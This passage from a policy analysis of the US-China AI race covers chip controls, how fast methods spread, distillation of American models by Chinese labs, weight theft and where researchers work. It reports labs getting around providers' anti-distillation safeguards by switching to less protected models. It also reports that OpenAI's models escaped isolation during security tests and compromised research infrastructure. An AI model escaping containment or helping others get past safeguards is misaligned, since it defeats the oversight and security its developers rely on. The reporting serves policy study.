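Chinese companies have been less eager than their government to give up Nvidia. In 2024, Huawei made about 200,000 AI chips, while roughly a million Nvidia chips entered China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed large orders for Nvidia chips. The controls have therefore probably given Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and their money and feedback help Huawei improve.

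But this help would have to be enormous to outweigh the chips that China has lost. Suppose that Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls. Its entire output in 2026 equals about 4% of Nvidia's, so China would have had more compute if it could have bought more than 4% of what Nvidia made. For now, the controls leave China with less compute on almost any assumption. That could change if they helped China make advanced lithography machines many years sooner, but even then the benefit would mostly arrive in the 2030s.

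It is harder to tell whether scarcity has made Chinese labs more efficient. A good test would compare how much compute Chinese and American labs needed to reach the same level of ability by the same date. If the controls had this effect, Chinese labs should have gained an efficiency advantage after 2022 that they didn't have before. Their apparent efficiency today is weak evidence of this, because distillation also reduces the compute they appear to need. American labs can also adopt any efficient method that a Chinese lab publishes and apply it to far more chips.

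A year under the November rule should provide better evidence, since Chinese labs would have to keep up while using much less foreign compute. But American companies are also making distillation harder, so if Chinese models fall behind, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

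## How fast do new methods spread to followers?

Chinese labs stay closer to the American frontier than their share of the world's chips would suggest, probably in part because they don't have to discover everything themselves. Algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute, usually starts in one lab and spreads to many. Much of this spread is legal. Researchers publish papers, companies release weights, and anyone who sees a new kind of model working knows that it is possible.

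### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-known case of fast catch-up is reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI announced the first, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a hard maths exam for American high-school students, with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI revealed that o1 was trained with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, and that it improved steadily with more of this training and more time to think, but kept the details of the method secret. It also hid o1's raw reasoning from users, partly for "competitive advantage", which Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took to mean stopping rivals from training on that reasoning.

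DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME math problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 71.5%, compared with o1's 77.3%. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about a tenth of o1's, though the figure for o1 is a rough guess.

DeepSeek also explained its method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they gave the company's V3 model problems with answers that software could check. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a reward if it reached the right answer in the right format. The software then compared each reward with the others in its group:

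advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that four of the 16 solutions are right, and that a right solution earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the solutions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. A common alternative uses a second model, about as large as the first, to predict rewards. Comparing solutions within a group makes that second model unnecessary. DeepSeek had published this technique, called GRPO, before OpenAI announced o1, so it already had a key ingredient for building a similar model.

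Over 10,400 rounds of this training, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek gave it no human examples of reasoning, but its solutions grew longer and it began to check its own work. R1 needed further training, mainly to make its reasoning readable and improve its performance on other tasks.

DeepSeek released R1's weights along with its training method. A longer version of the paper gives the training settings and the number of practice problems of each kind, including 26,000 in maths and 17,000 in coding. The company also released smaller models, based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, that it had trained on R1's answers.

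The four-month gap slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek was, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. R1 also caught up more in some areas than in others. It couldn't use tools such as search engines, and it was not much better than V3 at software engineering. Guo and colleagues explain that software tasks take a long time to check, which slows reinforcement learning.

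R1 also cost more than many people thought. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) puts its training cost at under $6 million and concludes that large-scale training on text gives no lasting advantage. But *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) notes that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run of V3 and leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also cites an estimate of $1.6 billion for the company's servers. DeepSeek could follow OpenAI quickly because it already had a strong model, a suitable algorithm and a lot of chips.

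### What followers save

Even a company that publishes nothing reveals to its competitors which idea works. For example, Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 to predict the shapes of proteins. Epoch AI recounts that a small academic team, knowing only the broad outline of DeepMind's design, built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

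Open weights save followers more work, since they can start from the finished model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. The success of DeepSeek's R1 also encouraged other companies to share their models. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

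The training compute needed to reach a given capability also falls quickly. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* analyzes models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the compute needed to match a benchmark score someone else had already reached fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with a range of twofold to 200-fold. At a 20-fold annual decline, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about nine months without buying more chips. At threefold, it would need just over two years.

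The higher rate is probably an overestimate. The estimates for individual scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some are based on only two or three models. Critics pointed out that developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models save compute in training partly by using more when they answer. One critic still agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catching up.

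### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs help the leader as well as followers, so they don't necessarily close the gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time, including for the developer with the largest budget.

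Suppose that training a model with some new capability costs $1 billion in 2030. Alder spends $1 billion on training each year, Birch $100 million and Cedar $20 million. If each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute every year and better methods make that compute three times as effective, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the cost falls by a factor of 4.5 a year.

| Year | Cost of the capability | Who can afford it | What Alder's new model would have cost in 2030 |
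|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $1 billion | Alder | $1 billion |
| 2031 | $222 million | Alder | $4.5 billion |
| 2032 | $49 million | Alder and Birch | $20 billion |
| 2033 | $11 million | All three | $91 billion |

Birch gets the capability about 18 months after Alder. By then, Alder can train a model that would have cost $10 billion in 2030, so it still has ten times as much effective compute as Birch. If Alder also raised its budget each year and Birch didn't, Alder's advantage would grow.

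Pilz and colleagues describe an exception for tasks that have a ceiling, beyond which better performance is impossible or useless. For example, software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly mattered. Once the leader is near a ceiling, the performance effect fades and followers catch up. In a direct contest, though, even a slightly better model can bring a large reward.

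The access effect matters more if the goal is to keep a dangerous capability away from China altogether, because it brings that capability within reach of Chinese labs even if their budgets don't grow. The performance effect is more encouraging for the balance of power, since American labs can keep moving ahead as older capabilities spread.

### Methods that pay off at large scale

The example assumes that a better method helps every developer equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this is often wrong. The researchers tried to explain an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a 22,000-fold gain in total. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The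 improvements they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and others in the literature explained less than another tenfold.

Most of the rest seems to come from methods that work better the more compute a developer has. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, a design common before 2017, and transformers, the design nearly all language models now use, at various sizes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16.

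Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the largest models of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every scale contributed only 2.6 (352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400).

Developers with little compute therefore gained much less from a decade of research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that at 10^18 calculations, efficiency doubled about every 13 months rather than every eight, almost entirely because of the transformer. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the study, puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year if the data and model size stay the same.

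Gains that depend on scale put universities at a greater disadvantage than DeepSeek. Chinese labs already train very large transformers, so they have had most of these gains too. They would have trouble with a future method that helps only at a scale they can't reach, and they might not recognise its value because it can look unimpressive in a small experiment.

The study's largest models had 29 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as Kimi K3, so its conclusions about frontier models depend on a very long extrapolation. It also leaves out better data and reinforcement learning. The 2024 paper had looked for gains that grow with scale and concluded that they were negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another interpretation, that labs may have developed methods suited to large scale because their compute was growing. If so, labs that are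 short of chips might find methods that work well at smaller scales.

A broader study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), supports the idea that followers can catch up to old capabilities more easily than they can reach new ones. It compared the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models, but methods mattered far more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold in about two years.

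Mertens and colleagues also estimated how efficiently each company used its compute. DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as a typical small developer, while Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient. This doesn't fit DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency. But the study relies mainly on one knowledge test and estimates compute from the sizes of a model and its training text, so it provides little evidence about reasoning models, which DeepSeek is best known for.

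Gundlach and colleagues find slow progress at small scale, yet developers can match old benchmark scores with far less compute each year. Better data probably explains much of the difference. Developers now filter their training text carefully and use models to write more of it. Epoch AI includes these improvements in its guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to 50-fold. Some of the better data comes from stronger models' answers, so distillation accounts for part of the apparently fast spread of research.

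### Secrecy on both sides

American labs publish much less than they used to. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think methods now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and researchers who change employers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some insights give their owner an advantage for only weeks, and others possibly for years. Outsiders could easily notice reasoning models and work out the idea, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* roughly estimates that, on average, being an insider is like hearing the industry's semi-public news and rumours two and a half months early. Chinese labs are probably further from those rumours than someone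 in San Francisco, so their delay may well be longer.

In the simple model that converts compute into months, learning new methods two and a half months late adds only about one month to China's lag, and learning them a year late would add about five. Secrecy therefore has to last a long time to make much difference, unless it protects a breakthrough much larger than a normal year's progress.

Followers also need time to train a model after they learn a new method. Epoch AI points out that a follower who understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept advancing. Followers have to do a lot of research as well. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese labs with far less compute than Anthropic, use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could copy what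 they needed. Epoch AI concludes that followers probably can't make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute, although another breakthrough like reasoning models might change that.

American labs also pick up methods from Chinese labs, and they don't have to publish what they learn from DeepSeek's papers. An open Chinese lab therefore gives its American competitors more than it gets from their papers.

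Some Chinese companies now share less. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others, and Z.ai is withholding GLM-5.4's weights for now. This could slow Chinese labs down by making them repeat one another's work, and they have less compute for duplicated experiments than American labs do. It doesn't stop American methods from reaching China.

### What spreads within months

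A capability can spread within months if outsiders can guess roughly how it works and software can check the answers. Competition maths met both conditions, and a lab with a good base model needed relatively little extra compute to learn it. Small models also retain maths ability well. Epoch AI reports that a seven-billion-parameter version of R1 scored 92.8% on MATH, an easier test than AIME, compared with 97.3% for R1 itself. On GPQA's science questions, it scored only 49.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1. The small model lacked much of R1's ability in science, even though DeepSeek had shared everything needed to run it.

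The ability to do work that takes many hours seems to spread more slowly. To train a model for such work, developers need realistic practice tasks and reliable ways to judge the results, and a paper can describe these without supplying them. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including such practice tasks. Kimi K3 fits this pattern. It ranked first for building web pages but did much worse on long simulated cyberattacks.

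How long an American lead would last after AGI therefore depends partly on what the last step is. If it is an idea as easy to guess as the one behind o1, Chinese labs with strong models and enough chips could follow within months. If AGI requires a far larger training run or a vast collection of practice tasks, they could still need years to build it, even if they knew exactly how the Americans did it.

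## How much have Chinese labs gained from copying US models?

Besides learning from published research, Chinese labs train their models on the outputs of American models. Anthropic alone has accused seven labs of doing so without permission. Training on these outputs has probably shortened China's lag by a few months. Stealing a model's weights would give China the complete model at once and could shorten the lag much more.

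### What a student model learns

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's answers much as it would from any other text.

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that an authorised student model can learn from the teacher model's internal probabilities as well as its output. If the teacher gives "rose" a 60% chance of being the next word, "increased" 35% and "fell" almost none, the student learns that the first two words fit and the third doesn't. An outsider usually sees only the word the teacher chose, so it needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

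A model learns more from another model's answers if they include the reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model on full maths solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3%. On MATH, a harder test, the model scored between 12% and 16% after training on full solutions and 11% after training on final answers alone. Some of the GSM8K gain may come from learning how to set out an answer, since the model could hardly do the test before. The model was also about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3, so these results don't show how much a frontier model would gain.

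Alibaba measured the savings with its own models by having a larger Qwen model correct a smaller Qwen3 model's attempts at each problem. The smaller model then scored 74% on the AIME maths exam, compared with 55% after training on ready-made answers. Training with corrections took about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning would have needed. A lab that copies a competitor's model has less access to that model and would probably save less.

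A teacher model can also grade a student model's work or write practice tasks for it, and Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have used Claude for both. This could help the labs train models to do long tasks, for which good practice material is scarce.

But a student model can't learn a skill from its teacher unless someone asks questions that bring it out, and it has no access to the teacher's weights or training methods. It may also pick up the teacher's style more easily than its ability. Li summarises a 2023 warning by Gudibande and colleagues that imitation barely closed the gap between student and teacher on tasks unlike those in the student's training examples.

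The student's developer also needs a lot of compute, because the student has to be a strong model already. If each of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot for May to July 2026 contained 5,000 words, they would total 115 billion words, only about 1% of a training text of ten trillion words. They could matter much more in later training, where DeepSeek needed only tens of thousands of maths and coding problems for R1. Beren (2026) writes in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that labs mostly use distilled answers to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which then produces the biggest gains. Labs have to supply the chips for reinforcement learning themselves.

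### What American companies have reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers. They mainly wanted Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

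The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are far larger.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
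| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |

The seventh lab, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Some of the exchanges in the table may never have become training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

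Other American companies have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, Just Security reports. Google has also published evidence of Chinese campaigns, according to *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

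The best-known accusation, that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable to build Kimi K3, has the weakest public support. Michael Kratsios of the White House made it in July, but *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) notes that he didn't explain how the government knew. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3 came out, so Fable could have influenced only the last stages of K3's training. Anthropic said in September that Moonshot's traffic went mostly to its Opus models, and the only attempt to copy Fable it described was by Z.ai. The evidence that Moonshot copied some Claude model is therefore stronger than the evidence that it copied Fable.

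Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, because only the company has the logs, and it competes with the labs it accuses. But anyone can see one sign of copying in Kimi K3, which sometimes identifies itself as Claude. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert considers this a natural result of training on Claude's answers, though a model could also pick it up from Claude's answers on public web pages.

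The labs have said little about the accusations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to those made in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and Moonshot did not answer Johnson's questions about K3. DeepSeek has addressed the charge for one model, V3. In their longer paper on R1, its researchers wrote that the web pages used to train V3 contained answers from OpenAI's models, but that they had not included them deliberately.

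Fudan University, in Shanghai, questions American motives, arguing that the US has used the issue of distillation to rally its companies, Congress and government agencies around a common agenda. Critics quoted by Johnson object that American labs also built their models largely on other people's writing, mostly without asking or paying for it. Copying also happens in the other direction. The American lab Thinking Machines did the initial training of its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it on data generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* notes that Thinking Machines could do so legally.

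### Two Chinese models and their hacking skills

A popular argument that distillation explains much of China's progress is based on Kimi K3, which performs well in general but poorly at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links this gap to training on Claude's answers, which would contain little about hacking because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests.

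Anthropic's own research casts doubt on this explanation. The company found that a distilled model can gain dangerous hacking skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about hacking, because general reasoning ability carries over. If that is right, Claude's refusals should not have held K3 back so much. K3 may have done poorly for another reason, such as weaker initial training.

Z.ai's next open-weight model did far better. In September, an American AI developer reported that it could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) relays this finding in a joint report with the House's China committee and concludes that China is no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. China's lag in hacking may therefore have shrunk considerably since the British and American institutes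 tested K3.

Distillation may have contributed to this too. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up because of the safeguards. It then turned to another American lab's top model, which Z.ai employees thought was less protected, and used an older Claude model to grade the answers. But Z.ai also built its own hacking exercises from public data, and training on those could have produced some of the improvement.

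The delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is more direct evidence. One of The Business Times' anonymous sources blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.ai must have depended on copying to some extent. However, this is one person's account, and GLM-5.5 would have been difficult to build anyway, because it has about four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in the meantime.

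### How many months is it worth?

Chinese labs also do a lot of original engineering. Chan says they store a model's weights with less precision so that it runs on fewer or weaker chips, and that efficiency is more central to their research than to that of American labs. Moonshot designed Kimi K2 Thinking to use only four bits for each weight. In July, Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't think distillation could explain K3's performance, Axios reports. OpenAI has accused Chinese labs of copying, so he had little reason to understate how much it helped them.

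The volume of copied answers is also a poor guide to their value. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert's article in Interconnects, finds the likely effect of the campaigns disclosed in February "very mixed" and suggests that DeepSeek's small number of exchanges might have served only for a minor experiment. That explanation is less convincing now that Anthropic has reported 12 million DeepSeek exchanges over two weeks.

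K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was close to the trend for earlier Chinese models. Some people take this as a sign that distillation from the latest American models did not give K3 an unusual boost. But OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025, so the trend may already include the effects of distillation.

Based on the simple model that converts compute into months, Chinese models are two or three months closer to the American frontier than China's compute implies. If distillation accounts for the whole difference, it is worth roughly that much. The true figure could be smaller if Chinese labs also use their chips more efficiently, or larger if they learn American methods late.

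Stopping distillation would therefore probably not be enough to give the United States the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants. Chinese labs could also replace some of the copied answers with answers from human experts. Beren, whose own company, Zyphra, distils, suspects that labs distil mainly because hiring experts is slow and expensive, and notes that China has plenty of experts.

Epoch AI argues that training on a competitor's outputs, known as distillation, mainly helps a lab catch up, and that the lab would need better methods or data of its own to overtake the competitor. Catching up could still make overtaking easier later. Chinese labs also get help from American models in other ways. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to build software for developing its models and to research new designs.

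### Safeguards and laws

American companies look for suspicious patterns of use, ban the accounts behind them and sometimes ask customers to prove their identity. They also hide or summarise their models' reasoning. Summaries reveal less than full reasoning, but *The Distillation Game* found that a student model can still learn from them.

Strong safeguards seem to make copying harder, but labs then move to less protected models. Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy, according to a person familiar with the company cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). One company's safeguards therefore do little for the American lead unless the others have similar ones. Safeguards that work now may also fail later. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*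 (2026) points to other areas of AI security where defences passed tests against fixed attacks but later failed against attackers who adapted.

In a memo on 23 April 2026, the White House argued that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can appear comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Lebovic (2026) quotes this passage in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, but thinks it is out of date and cites the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

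Congress has moved more slowly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill on distillation in the spring, according to Anthropic. In October, members of both parties proposed having the government's standards agency write guidance for companies (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and to put the labs responsible on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist.

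Blacklisting may not deter Chinese labs much. Z.ai is already on the US Entity List, and Anthropic says Z.ai distilled Claude anyway. Distillation campaigns already break US companies' terms of use and often involve stolen payment cards, so making distillation clearly illegal would add little against labs in China. A clear ban might do more against resellers in countries that cooperate with the United States.

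The surest way to prevent distillation is to keep a model private. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. If an American company built AGI and kept it in-house, Chinese labs could not distil it, though someone could still steal the weights. The company would also give up much of the income that pays for its chips.

### Stolen weights and secrets

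In its 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND ranked defences by the attackers they should stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
3. criminal gangs and malicious insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable states
5. those states' highest-priority operations

RAND thought that reaching the fifth level would take years and need help from government security agencies.

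AI companies publish little about how close they are to being able to protect their models' weights from state hackers. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it did not aim to stop a state programme that specifically targeted the company, which would require roughly the fourth or fifth of RAND's security levels. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during security tests and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, according to an OpenAI statement that Hansen cites. That doesn't mean anyone could have taken the weights, but a state's hackers could use similarly capable models in an attack.

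In the best-known theft of AI secrets, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied thousands of confidential pages about the company's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. He started in 2022 while secretly working with Chinese companies, and Google didn't discover it until the end of 2023. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Such designs would be most useful to a country that could manufacture advanced chips in large numbers, which China can't yet do.

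Stolen weights would be useful much sooner. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 1.4 terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. If a spy stole the leading American model on the day it reached AGI, China would have AGI that day too, however long the American lead had been. Chinese labs could also distil the stolen model without limits or the risk of a ban, and with access to all its internal probabilities.

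Chinese labs would still need chips to run a stolen model. The United States has about five times as much compute as China, so China could run only about a fifth as many copies if both countries devoted the same share of their chips to the model. The stolen model would also become outdated. If American effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, the newest American model after a year would be built with ten times as much effective compute as the stolen one. To keep up, China would have to improve the stolen model itself or steal a newer one.

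## Will the leading researchers stay?

Researchers who change employers take unpublished methods with them, so an American lead in methods depends partly on where researchers choose to work. Nearly nine in ten of the leading Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. But more than half of the world's leading researchers now start out in China, and most of them now stay there.

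### Where they train and work

The longest record comes from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the think tank MacroPolo launched in 2020. It follows people who publish at NeurIPS, a selective AI conference, and treats the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compared the conferences of 2019 and 2022. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series in September 2026 with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

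| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin authors who are in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2025 figures cover more than 10,000 authors, about 40% of the total. According to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, the figures come from career histories that researchers enter themselves on the site where they submit papers. People who fill in their histories may differ from those who don't, but The Economist got similar results from a random sample of papers from the same conference. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, half of the authors had started out in China and about 37% of top researchers were based there.

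The number of leading researchers working in the United States may have grown even though the American share fell. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. If the average number of authors per paper stayed the same, the number of authors working in the United States grew by about 60%, while the number in China more than tripled.

NeurIPS has over 25,000 authors, so counting all of them as "leading" researchers is also very broad. MacroPolo looked at the top 2% or so of researchers in 2022 and found the United States far ahead as a place to work. NeurIPS data also include only people who publish, and American labs publish less than they used to. Google was the top institution in 2022, but Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST held the first three places in 2025. Google may have fallen because it lost researchers, or just because it is publishing less.

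The United States depends on foreign researchers far more than China does. Only 13% of the world's leading researchers took their first degree in the United States, and about 89% of them stay in the country. Since the United States has 34% of the world's leading researchers, roughly two thirds of the leading researchers there took their first degree abroad (1 − 0.13 × 0.89 / 0.34 ≈ 0.66). The same calculation for China gives about 4%.

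Many of the foreigners are Chinese. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The Carnegie Endowment found that this share had risen by four percentage points by 2025. The proportion varies between labs. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) reports that half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China, according to a leaked list, but only 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university.

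### How many go back to China?

In *Who's Ahead*, Ma and Yang also report that 30 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China. Some news reports misread this ratio, including IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), which describes it as a count of moves in each direction. The ratio leaves out Chinese researchers who went to the United States and came home, and they matter most in judging whether departing researchers take American methods with them.

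*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) follows up on MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Because the group is so small, the true share who went to China could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. That is still low for a period that included the pandemic, several high-profile prosecutions of Chinese scientists and worsening relations between the two governments.

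But the average is a poor measure of the damage one departure can do. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) seems to suggest the opposite. It traced the careers of the people named on DeepSeek's first five papers and found work or study histories for 201 of the 223 authors. Of these, 111 had never worked or studied outside China. Only 49 had worked or studied in the United States, 31 of them for just a year. Nine had spent five years or more there, and six of those nine had since left.

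In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published an update that added DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 papers. The number of authors grew to 356, and 53.5% of those with known histories had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% had ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that America has trouble keeping the researchers it trains.

The DeepSeek data can't support that conclusion, because the study began with people who had worked for a Chinese company. A Chinese graduate of Stanford who stayed at Google would not appear in it. Sheehan and Zhuang began with people in the United States, so their study is a better guide to how many leave.

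The DeepSeek study is much stronger evidence that China can train a frontier team at home, and it may even understate China's ability to do so. Zegart and Johnston took the researchers' histories from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers, and the American institutions they list include Pfizer, a cancer centre and a children's hospital. They also say DeepSeek's founder moved back and forth between China and the United States, which doesn't fit the usual accounts of his career. OpenAlex has probably confused some of the researchers with other people of the same name, which would make the team look more international than it is.

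### How researchers turn into a lead

A small part of a lab's staff does much of the most important work. Only 31 people appear on all seven DeepSeek papers, and the company named 18 of R1's 194 contributors as core contributors. These people know which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from going wrong, and little of this gets into papers.

Under the simple model that converts compute into months, someone who joined a Chinese lab with a year's worth of unpublished American methods could give the lab a one-time gain of up to five months. The methods would soon go out of date, and the lab would then have to find newer ones itself or hire someone else who knew them.

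Researchers' output also depends on how many chips they can use. The company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, 凤凰网 reports. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute works out to about 55 H100-equivalents per researcher there. The five largest American owners of compute have about 1,000 per researcher in the United States. Much of that American compute serves customers, and many of the researchers are academics who can't use it, but a gap of 18 to one suggests that China is short of chips much more than of people. An extra researcher is probably worth more to an American lab, where they can run more experiments.

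This also helps American labs recruit, since ambitious researchers want to work where they can try their ideas at full scale. Tighter chip controls would make American labs more attractive still. But Chinese labs offer more of that opportunity than they used to. Sheehan and Zhuang note that five or ten years ago, a Chinese researcher who wanted to work at the frontier had few options at home.

### Visas, pay and recruitment

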